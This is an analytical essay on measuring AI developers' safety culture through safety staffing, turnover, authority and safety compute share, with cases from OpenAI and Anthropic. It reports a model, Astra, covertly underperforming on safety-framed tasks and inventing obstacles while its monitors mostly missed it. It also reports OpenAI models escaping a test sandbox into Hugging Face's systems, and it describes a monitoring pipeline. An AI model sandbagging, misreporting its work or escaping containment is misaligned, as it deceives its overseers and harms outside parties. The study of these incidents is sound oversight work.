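Counts of safety staff usually rely on team names, but developers keep reorganising their teams. OpenAI is the best-documented case. In May 2024, after the leaders of its Superalignment team quit, it moved the remaining members into its wider research organisation. In February 2026 it disbanded a seven-person team called Mission Alignment and gave its members other work, according to Intelligibberish. In July its safety teams began reporting to a new vice-president of research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

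*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. Both sides agreed that senior staff in existing teams were responsible for separate subjects, such as biological risk and cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. The number of people doing preparedness work might not have changed, even if the number on a team called Preparedness dropped to zero.

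A defender of these changes can argue that safety staff are more effective when they are spread around a company. Several AI safety experts told The Information in May 2024 that keeping the Superalignment team apart from other researchers may have been a mistake, partly because a separate team can create an us-versus-them dynamic. An alignment researcher who sits with the people training a model can suggest changes while they are still easy to make. On this view, a company with a good safety culture might have no safety department, and a low share of safety staff would be a poor reason to doubt a high score.

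I think this objection is correct about team names, so a count should follow the work people do. But it doesn't show that integration is harmless. A safety researcher in a product team may have a supervisor with a launch date to meet. A reorganised safety effort is also easier to cut quietly, because moving a few people's hours from testing to product work doesn't make the news the way closing a team does.

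Constantin raises a different worry, that the Preparedness change left no single team with the whole picture. OpenAI answered that the leaders for each subject all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. That meets part of the concern, because one person can still combine what the leaders know. But a headcount can't show whether Jain has enough staff and time to do so.

An assessor can check whether a reorganisation has spread safety work through a company or ended it. Before the reorganisation, the assessor lists the people on the affected team and the hours they spend on safety. A year later, the assessor counts how many of them are still at the company and how many hours they now spend on safety. If the total has held up, including any hours from new people, the work has spread. If most of the hours have gone, the company has cut the work, even if it called the change "integration".

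By that standard, the 2024 reorganisation looks mixed. Kokotajlo said that some who stayed at OpenAI had moved to teams where they could do similar work, but nearly half of the group had left. Those who left may have been reacting to the company's leaders rather than to the new structure, since several had resigned before OpenAI announced it. There is less evidence about Mission Alignment. Its leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist" and now studies how the world will change in response to AI. Assessors might disagree about whether that counts as safety work.

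### When AI agents do the research

Measuring safety work by headcount share means assuming that a team's output depends mainly on how many people it has. This was roughly true when people did nearly all the work, but it is much less true now that researchers hand tasks to AI agents, which write code and run experiments with little supervision.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at the list prices customers pay. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but the sum is still large enough to pay for another skilled employee. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson estimated the recent growth rate for OpenAI's researchers, also at list prices. At that pace, a two-month-old figure is too low by a factor of about four.

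OpenAI noted in an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher. A small safety team with many agents could therefore get more done than a big team with few.

The opposite could happen just as easily. Take an invented developer with 100 researchers, 10 of them in safety, all paid $600,000 a year. Each safety researcher uses $300,000 of AI a year, and each of the other 90 uses $900,000. The safety share of headcount is 10%. The safety share of all research labour, counting both pay and AI, is

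(10 × 0.9) ÷ (10 × 0.9 + 90 × 1.5) = 9 ÷ 144 ≈ 6%,

with the amounts in millions of dollars. If the other researchers then double their use of AI and the safety researchers don't, the share drops to 4%. The headcount share is still 10%, and a staff list would show no change at all.

Adding the cost of AI to the cost of people helps, but a dollar of AI buys more work on some tasks than on others. In OpenAI's November figures, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If safety research contains more of the tasks that agents are bad at, safety teams will get less work from the same AI budget.

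There is also evidence that a model may hold back on safety work in particular. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that staff had seen its GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and some as capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing, without telling anyone that it was doing less. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

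On those tasks, the model did about five-eighths as much work under the safety framing. That drop should not be generalised to all safety research, because it was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would raise doubts in many people. Still, a developer could give its safety team plenty of AI and get less work from it than anyone realised, and counting staff or dollars would not reveal the shortfall.

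For now, the practical approach is to report two separate figures, headcount and AI use per researcher, for both safety staff and everyone else. AI agents run on computing power, so safety staff's use of them also belongs in the safety compute share. If an analyst includes it in both measures, the measures will correlate partly because they overlap.

### Seniority, turnover and authority

The raw share of staff who work on safety counts a new graduate the same as a head of department. It also counts a team that loses and replaces half its members every year the same as a stable one. Leaders can build a large safety team for show without giving it any influence. A better measure would record how senior the safety staff are, whether they stay and what they have the authority to stop.

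Seniority is fairly easy to measure. One can calculate what fraction of the people within two reporting steps of the chief executive work mainly on safety, and check who manages those who do. When OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice-president responsible for both research and safety, the move required no change in headcount, but it made one person responsible for the trade-off between the two. Stan notes that this was the second time in less than two years that the company had put safety under a research lead.

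The useful measure of turnover is the annual departure rate among safety researchers divided by the rate among other researchers at the same company, because people leave fast-growing firms for many reasons. Kokotajlo's estimate implies that about 14 of 30 people left within several months. If other researchers had been leaving at 15% a year, a group of 30 would be expected to lose four or five people in a whole year. Chance would hardly ever produce 14 departures if people resigned independently, but colleagues may resign together. In a team of seven, a single resignation is a turnover of 14%, which is weak evidence of a problem.

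Departures of senior safety staff are worth recording separately. Johannes Heidecke, who took over from Lilian Weng as OpenAI's head of safety systems in 2024, left in July 2026, and Jain became his interim successor. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had quit by early October and argued in The Atlantic that AI developers should run like nuclear plants. Barrett (2026) described in *AI safety shake-up* how safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic in the same week in February. One was Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research, who, according to Intelligibberish, complained in his farewell letter of "constant pressures to set aside what matters most".

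A resignation over safety does not necessarily count against a developer, because the developer must first have hired someone who cares about safety. With two or three safety staff, xAI could hardly have had a wave of safety resignations. Some people who leave over safety never held a safety job. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September drew 159 million views on X, had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, credits Coxon's post with bringing the debate about existential risk to the centre of public conversation. A count of safety staff would have missed his departure. Exit interviews across the whole company, with a standard question about safety, would catch such cases.

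Authority to delay a release is the hardest of these to measure and probably the most informative. An assessor would want to know whether anyone in a safety job can delay a launch without the chief executive's agreement, how often safety staff asked for a delay in the past year, and how often they got one. If nobody asked, there may have been nothing wrong, or staff may have been afraid to ask. Interviews could help to tell which. As with the staffing items, the culture survey should drop its question about the power of safety personnel before anyone compares its scores with this measure.

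Headcount also loses more of its meaning than authority does as agents take over research. OpenAI's September report states that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. As long as that remains true, it matters a great deal whether any of those people work on safety, even if agents run most of the experiments.

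## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Ten months later it dissolved the team at the centre of that research, and people who knew the team's work said it had never received anything close to a fifth. The promise specified a percentage, a purpose and a four-year period, which is more than most corporate safety promises do, but it was still vague enough for OpenAI to maintain that it was keeping the promise.

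### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the pledge twice, in slightly different words. In the opening paragraph, the company announces a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, and dedicates 20% of the compute it has secured to date to "this effort". Compute means computing power, mostly time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. Further down, the company dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to follow human intent when they are much smarter than people. It calls the Superalignment team its chief bet but expects many teams to contribute.

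The words "secured to date" limit the pledge to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, however much it acquired later. Even that amount is uncertain, because "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. The phrase about four years is also ambiguous, since it could describe when OpenAI would use the compute or when the compute would arrive. The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", while The Decoder, an AI news site, wrote of "today's secured computing power". Leike did not mention a cutoff date when he wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", in a post quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

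### What the team received

Leike resigned in May 2024, within days of Sutskever, and wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until they "reached a breaking point". Leike added that for several months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute.

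Leike described both a weak safety culture and a shortage of safety compute at the same company, which matches the second prediction. But his posts aren't an independent test of that prediction, because both observations came from one person, who had just lost a long argument about priorities.

Four days after Leike's posts, Fortune published a fuller account, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which relied on half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. According to the sources, OpenAI reset each team's compute budget every quarter, and Superalignment's budget never came close to 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra GPU capacity for new projects, but OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected Superalignment's requests.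 Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

The team had about 25 people when it closed. It completed some research, including a December 2023 paper on experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

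Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute started. Five said access got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back after a staff revolt. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over its share of compute. Another source said the problems had been there from the beginning.

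This disagreement over when the refusals began affects how much can be inferred from them about OpenAI's safety culture. If they began with the crisis, they may have had more to do with a feud among senior people than with anyone's view of safety, and the team's compute would seem to have depended on one man's standing rather than on shared priorities. If they began in the summer of 2023, the feud can't explain them, and the pledge probably never had much support from the people who controlled the chips.

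In April 2026, Tech Brew relayed a New Yorker investigation, which reported that the team had received only around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. This probably means 1% to 2% of the company's total computing power at the time. Old chips do less work per hour than new ones, so if the figure is a share of chips, the team's share of the computing power was even smaller.

The following month Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said OpenAI had become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products. Her account agrees with Leike's about the company's priorities, and she gave it in court under her own name, although Musk's lawyers had called her. The reported testimony doesn't cover how much compute the safety teams had.

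A more charitable explanation of the refusals may be that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, cared about safety but thought Superalignment's research was a poor use of scarce chips. Their replies to Leike emphasized testing the models then under development much more than theoretical ways to make future models safe. If that was their reason, the chips would probably have gone to other safety work, and safety's share of OpenAI's computing power would have held up even though Superalignment had too little. Neither Kahn's report nor OpenAI's replies show where the chips went.

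### OpenAI's defence

In July 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% "of its computing resources to research on AI safety", in a letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024). They asked it to describe the steps it was taking if so, or to give the percentage it was actually dedicating if not. This was a poor way to get a number, because OpenAI had to supply one only if it admitted to breaking its promise.

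OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company continued to uphold the 20 percent commitment, NDTV (2024) reported. He wrote that the commitment had always applied to safety efforts across the company, not to a specific team. Kwon did not say how much compute safety work had received so far. Altman also said on X that the commitment applied across the whole company.

The 2023 announcement supports part of this defence. OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, so Kahn's sources could be right about Superalignment's budget even if the company kept to the literal pledge. But the compute was for superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI had described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. Kwon's letter referred to AI safety in general, a much larger category that would include a filter that stops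 ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice. Such a filter would hardly count towards the pledge as announced.

Altman's post also omitted the words "secured to date", so The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* described a pledge of at least 20% of the company's computing resources. A reader of that article alone would think OpenAI had promised a fifth of all the computing power it owned or rented, which by then was far more than the actual pledge.

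OpenAI's later statements do little to settle the matter. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) does not mention the pledge, but the document covers promises made at international AI summits, so the omission is weak evidence. In 2026 The New Yorker asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety. According to Tech Brew, a representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." This offhand remark can't establish how OpenAI uses its chips, but if the company had been saving most of the promised compute for the fourth year, which was about to start, it would probably have known who was going to use it.

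*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources towards safety. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new safety monitoring required about 20% more compute. This figure is unrelated to the 20% pledge.

### What 20 percent amounts to

One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

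OpenAI's rapid growth makes all of these smaller than they sound. Its computing capacity, measured by the electrical power its computers use, rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and a projected 1.9 in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*. For 2026 it committed to spending about $50 billion on compute, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. It is therefore reasonable to assume that capacity triples every year. If OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023, it would have 300 in July 2024, 900 in July 2025 and 2,700 in July 2026.

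The table shows how much compute alignment research would get under each reading, as a share of OpenAI's capacity at the start of each year. The last row is one example of leaving most of the compute until the end.

| Reading of the pledge | July 2023 | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve 20% of the 2023 stock every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Spend 5% of the 2023 stock a year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
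| Spend 1% of the 2023 stock a year, then 17% in the last year | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Real figures give a similar result for the first row. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* dates the 0.2 gigawatts to the end of 2023, and OpenAI presumably had less in July. A fifth of 0.2 gigawatts is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 1.9 gigawatts projected for 2025.

Growth in electrical power also understates growth in computing power, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Allowing for this, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, even a fifth of OpenAI's July 2023 capacity, reserved every year, would be only 0.3% of its capacity by July 2026.

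The senators' version, a fifth of all OpenAI's computing resources, is a far bigger promise. Over the four years it would come to

0.2 × (100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700) = 800 units.

Reserving a fifth of the 2023 stock every year comes to 80 units in total, and using 5% of it a year comes to 20. The literal pledge was 2% of all the computing OpenAI would do in those years on the generous reading and 0.5% on the others. The senators were asking about a commitment ten to forty times as large as the one OpenAI announced.

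The New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2% covers a team that existed only during the pledge's first year. If the pledge meant that the team should have 20% from the beginning, OpenAI did not keep it, according to both that figure and Kahn's sources, who compared the team's budget with the July 2023 stock of computing power.

The figure also falls short of 5%, though by less than the table suggests. If OpenAI's capacity tripled each year at a steady rate, it would have grown about two and a half times by May 2024, and 5% of the 2023 stock would have been only 2% of the total. If the 1% to 2% describes the team's last few weeks, the top of that range would just be enough. Averaged over the team's ten months, 5% of the original stock would have been about 3% of OpenAI's capacity. The team probably received less than it should have under this reading, but the evidence is weaker.

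If OpenAI planned to use most of the compute in the fourth year, a slow start would not break the pledge, and no one could judge before July 2027 whether the company had kept it. That schedule would fit OpenAI's research plan, which was to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, and only then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its efforts. But the table shows that the compute left for the final year would be about 0.6% of OpenAI's capacity, which is small by the company's current standards.

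By 2027 the pledge will also be very easy to keep. In the fourth year, 1% of OpenAI's capacity is 27 units, more than the 20 units that the second and third readings require over the whole period. If any safety work counts, as Kwon's letter implies, OpenAI could meet the pledge under those readings by using 1% of its compute for safety in that year alone. Even the most generous literal reading requires 80 units, only 3% of that year's compute. A developer with a poor safety culture could easily use that much for filters and monitoring for commercial reasons, so an announcement in 2027 that OpenAI had kept its pledge would be little evidence of a good safety culture.

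### Promised, allocated, used and refused

People who argue about the pledge tend to confuse four things: the compute that leaders promise to safety, the compute they budget for it, the compute that safety researchers use, and the requests for more compute that leaders refuse. These can differ widely within one company in the same quarter.

A company gives up almost nothing when it makes a promise, and it can benefit immediately. OpenAI's announcement was partly a job advertisement for excellent machine-learning researchers, who want to know how many chips they will get. A developer that doesn't care about safety has the same reason to make an attractive offer, so a promise is the worst of the four guides to culture.

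Allocations are more informative because leaders can't give the same chips to two teams. OpenAI had other uses for its chips; its finance chief, Sarah Friar, says the company "firmly believes" it could have grown faster with more compute, according to The Decoder. A quarterly budget also leaves a dated record that an assessor could inspect. The assessor would have to convert the number of chips into computing work, because a large allocation may consist of the company's oldest chips. Leaders might also cut the budget halfway through the quarter.

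The safety compute share should be based on actual use, because that shows how much computing the research got. Use is a less direct guide to leaders' priorities, since it also depends on the researchers. In 2023, a team of 25 might not have had enough experiments ready to fill a fifth of OpenAI's machines, even if the company's leaders had made them available. A safety team that uses half its allocation might be hiring slowly or short of good ideas, but if it uses all of its allocation and keeps asking for more, the company's leaders are setting the limit.

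How leaders handle requests for extra compute should reflect safety culture best, because chips are scarce and each request requires the kind of choice Zohar's theory is about. At OpenAI, top managers made these choices themselves.

Refusals of a safety team's compute requests mean little unless they are compared with other teams' refusals, because every team goes short when chips are scarce. Suppose a developer grants its safety researchers 25% of the extra GPU hours they request and its other researchers 60%. The next year chips are scarcer, and the figures fall to 20% and 30%. The safety team now gets a smaller share of what it requests, but it is doing better relative to the other teams, because its success rate has risen from about two-fifths of theirs to two-thirds.

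Kahn's sources said that leaders routinely rejected Superalignment's requests, but didn't say how often leaders rejected requests from the rest of the company. If OpenAI was turning down nearly everyone in early 2024, the rejections are much weaker evidence about its safety culture than they first appear.

Researchers also adapt their requests to the answers they expect. A team whose requests are always refused may stop asking, which would make its refusal rate look better, and a team whose leaders halve every request will learn to ask for double. A team with a large budget may request extra compute only for its least useful experiments, in which case refusals would be justified. An assessor should read the request log alongside the budgets, compare requests of similar size from the same quarter, and ask researchers which experiments they decided not to propose.

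## What counts as safety compute

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research compute during one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In August, OpenAI put the overhead of its new safety monitoring at roughly 20%. The companies measured different kinds of work and divided by different totals, so the figures don't show that OpenAI gave safety more than three times the share that Anthropic did.

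The safety compute share is

computing power used for safety work ÷ all the computing power the developer used,

with both amounts covering the same period. To apply the formula, someone has to choose a unit, a total, a period and a definition of safety work, and each choice can change which developer comes out ahead.

### Units, totals and periods

The obvious unit, the chip-hour (one chip running for one hour), counts old and new chips equally, even though new chips do more computing in an hour. Suppose a safety team uses 10,000 hours on old chips, while everyone else uses 90,000 hours on new chips that are four times as fast and cost three times as much. Safety gets 10% of the chip-hours, 3.6% of the spending and 2.7% of the computing. The 2.7% is the best guide to what the safety researchers could do. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies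 log the hours and chip type of every workload, then weight the hours by chip type. Spending is easier to measure because accountants already track it, but it also depends on the prices the company negotiated.

It makes sense to sort workloads by purpose and count training, testing and research by AI agents whenever they are for safety. Counting only one type of computing, such as training runs, would miss a lot of safety work. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is mostly inference, which means running a model rather than training it, and so is the work of AI research agents. In the week when safety took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute, AI-driven research took about 12%, and the two can overlap because an agent can run a safety experiment.

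Safety compute can be measured as a share of all compute or of research compute only. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its 2024 compute spending into research and development, but only about half of its 2025 spending. If safety had received 6% of research compute in both years, its share of all compute would have fallen from 4.5% to 3% only because OpenAI was serving more customers. Research compute is therefore the better total for a test of culture, just as safety's share of headcount is better measured without sales staff.

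Finally, the measurement period matters because developers' compute is growing fast. Suppose a developer's compute triples every year, and it gives safety 5 units each quarter. If it uses 100 units in total in the first quarter, safety's share is 5% that quarter, 2.2% in the fourth quarter and 3.2% for the whole year. All three figures are correct, so the developer could publish whichever it preferred. A single week is even less reliable, because it may include a big training run or fall between two. A full year is the fairest basis for comparing developers, with quarterly figures alongside to show the trend.

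### Four kinds of safety work

Discussions of safety compute often lump together four uses that have little in common.

| Use | What makes it grow | Commercial reason to pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Leaders' decisions and researchers' ideas | Weak, for work on future models |
| Pre-release evaluation | The number of models and the depth of testing | Mixed: it finds faults but can delay a launch |
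| Monitoring of models in use | The amount of use | Strong |
| Safety training that improves the product | The size and number of training runs | Strong |

The compute a developer spends on monitoring can grow without any change in its priorities. Anthropic runs one system that checks its AI agents' actions before they happen and another that reviews them afterwards, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. The first system covered more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about 0.002% of them. The second flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. If Anthropic's agents did twice as much work, the same checks would need about twice the compute.

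Safety training is the hardest use of compute to separate from ordinary development. In August OpenAI listed alignment techniques that it was extending to more stages of training, including making models more honest about their limitations and discouraging them from exploiting flaws in how they are graded. Both make a model safer, but they also improve the product, since a customer who asks for working software doesn't want a model that fakes the test results. Nobody can observe how much of this training a developer would have done for commercial reasons alone, so there is no direct way to count only the extra compute used for safety.

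Evaluation has a milder form of the same problem. A developer can use a test of how well a model finds software flaws to justify delaying the model or to advertise it, but an assessor can at least ask whether a worrying result could have stopped the release.

The share of research compute used for alignment research and pre-release evaluation is probably the best measure for testing the prediction, and it matches the narrow definition of safety staff. As with staff, the developer should publish all four uses separately so that readers can recalculate the share.

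### The monitoring system of August 2026

OpenAI announced its monitoring costs together with a slowdown in training, after two events. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped from their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code and AI models. On August 7, OpenAI concluded from early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety rules.

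OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller ones to check its safeguards.

The monitoring system first runs simple detectors on the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. The detectors pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of problems such as data theft. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

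OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though the share varies considerably between workloads. The system covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and any other inference in which Astra uses tools. According to Constantin, OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the extra compute.

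To convert the 20% into a share of all compute, we need to know how much of OpenAI's work the system covers. Suppose the company used 100 units of compute before it added the monitoring. If the system covers 10 of them, monitoring adds 2 units, or 2% of the new total of 102. If it covers 30, the share is 5.7%. Even if it covers all 100, the share is 16.7% rather than 20%, because the monitoring itself adds to the total.

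More importantly, none of this is research. Monitoring may catch a model that is trying to break into another company, but no one learns from it how to build a model that wouldn't try. The 20% therefore can't be compared with Anthropic's 6%, or with the 20% that OpenAI pledged to alignment in 2023.

The pause could also change the safety compute share, depending on what the developer did with the chips. For example, a developer might use 100 units of compute a week, including 5 for safety and 40 for training, and pause the training for 2 weeks of a 13-week quarter.

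- If the 40 units stand idle, safety's share of the compute used rises from 5% to 5.3%, although safety gets nothing extra.
- If they go to other capability research, the share stays at 5%.
- If they go to safety work, it rises to 11.2%.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI's compute moved rather than stopped, so the first case probably doesn't apply. An assessor would need the logs to tell which of the other cases does.

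The numerator doesn't include what a developer gives up by holding back a training run, even though that may be a bigger sacrifice than paying for the monitoring. OpenAI also made a less conspicuous choice that the share wouldn't reflect. Many research workloads had to wait until engineers could move them to more secure systems, and the company said it was moving safety and alignment work first. The order in which workloads are moved is good evidence of a developer's priorities when they all need the same engineers.

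### Spending before and after an incident

Safety spending after a public incident is weaker evidence of a good safety culture than the same spending before it. A developer whose models have just broken into another company's systems has to reassure customers, regulators and possibly a court, so it would probably pay for more monitoring even if its leaders cared only about revenue.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 80% of developers with strong safety cultures and 20% of those with weak ones would pay for broad monitoring before anything had gone wrong. For a developer that seemed equally likely to have either culture, paying early would raise the probability of a strong one from 50% to 80%. If 95% of the strong group and 80% of the weak group would pay after a public break-in, paying then would raise the probability only to 54%.

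By this reasoning, OpenAI's measures deserve different weights. The Hugging Face break-in showed that OpenAI had not been monitoring every training run in which models used tools, and closing that gap was close to the minimum response. The extra monitoring of Astra is better evidence of safety culture because Astra had played no part in the break-in and OpenAI acted on a preliminary test result, although it did so within weeks of a serious embarrassment.

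An earlier case from the same summer falls somewhere in between. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff access to a model built for long tasks and found failures that its evaluations had not caught. The company withdrew access, built new evaluations and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, then restored limited access. This spending was also a reaction, but to problems OpenAI had found itself during limited internal use, and a company that didn't care about safety might have kept using the model.

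Incidents can even reverse the correlation between culture scores and safety compute. If the developers with the weakest cultures have the worst accidents and then use the most compute on repairs, low culture scores would go with high safety compute in a survey taken soon afterwards. An assessor should therefore record the share of compute used for safety before each incident, and check a year later whether the increase has lasted.

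Comparing how developers respond to similar incidents would also help. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its models at the end of July, and in August it said it saw no need to slow down. This comparison seems to favour OpenAI, though OpenAI may have had more to fix, because it also had Astra's test results to deal with and its agents had compromised its research systems.

### Anthropic's figures and Gan's model

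Anthropic's 6% is at least a share of research compute, which is closer to what the prediction requires. It comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, which proposes compute allocation as one of three measures for developers to publish. However, Gan notes that the estimate relies on best-effort labels for a single week. Anthropic also warned, as IT之家 reported, that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure the company's whole safety effort. This warning matters less when comparing developers that do similar research, although even they may favour methods that need very different amounts of compute.

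Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, apparently doesn't separate safety from other research, so it doesn't provide a more careful figure. As Gan quotes it, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool". Gan lists the pool's uses as research, developing models, internal work and service to customers, with no separate entry for safety. Anthropic also plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and Gan has to turn to the September estimate for a safety figure.

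Gan calculates from the prospectus that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 73% in the first half of 2026, went to research, model development, internal use and free users of Claude. If research took between half and three quarters of all compute, 6% of research compute would be 3% to 4.5% of the company's total. The prospectus also states that demand for compute has historically exceeded what Anthropic had available. This makes the safety share more informative, because almost any chip that ran a safety experiment could have earned money instead.

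Gan's model starts with a developer that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Gan labels this split an assumption, and Anthropic's accounts suggest that it overstates the customers' share. It may also overstate safety's share of research compute, which is 9% in Gan's split (5 of the 55 percentage points that go to research of either kind) and 6% at Anthropic.

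In the model, extra compute for safety can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service now but doesn't slow research. Taking it from capability research delays more capable models, by about three days for each percentage point under the model's assumptions. An assessor of culture should ask where a real developer gets its extra safety compute. A developer that serves fewer customers gives up revenue, while one that slows capability research risks losing ground to rivals. Safety's share of compute looks the same in both cases, but leaders who would readily make the first sacrifice might refuse the second.

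Gan also assumes that half of what a developer learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, and that compute has diminishing returns for the rest. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% would then speed up learning by only about a fifth. Although this result rests on assumptions, it is a plausible reason not to treat a developer with twice the share as twice as careful.

### Proposals for a minimum share

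Several groups want to set the safety share in advance instead of leaving it to each company's culture. Gan reports that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024) that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use. This is a share of spending, not compute, and it covers more than the safety work discussed here.

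The AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, set out a more detailed plan in *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026. One of its options would require developers to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Safety would then get at least 83% of research compute (25 of every 30 units). The group would start with a safety minimum of around 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies secretly used all of it for capability research, and raise it once the rules were working. It recommends trying a minimum of 5% to 20% now.

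The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capabilities, and doubts that a regulator could tell them apart. The plan would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of anything they count towards the minimum, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

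An assessor of safety culture could borrow the rule and count compute as safety compute only if the developer publishes the results. Unlike a count of papers, safety's share of compute wouldn't rise when a developer kept its capability research secret, because that research would still be in the total. The rule would miss safety work that should stay private, such as a study of how a model might help someone make a weapon. The group also concedes that companies might keep their best code out of experiments they had to publish, which would make the research less useful.

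Safety research can advance capabilities even when it is published. In its projections, the AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% of compute spent on safety would speed up capability research as much as an extra 5% spent on it directly. Gan tries the same ratio, one fifth, in some versions of the model. In the model, a regulator who doesn't know whether this spillover exists makes larger mistakes than one who doesn't know how productive safety research is. For a culture score, the spillover is another reason to discount safety work that a developer would have wanted anyway.

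The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, prefers a conditional rule to a fixed minimum. Regulators would set risk thresholds for automated AI research, and a developer that crossed one would have an incentive to move resources from the risky work to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Under such a rule, a low share of compute for safety in an ordinary year would mean little, and the test would be how far and how fast that share rose after the developer crossed a threshold.

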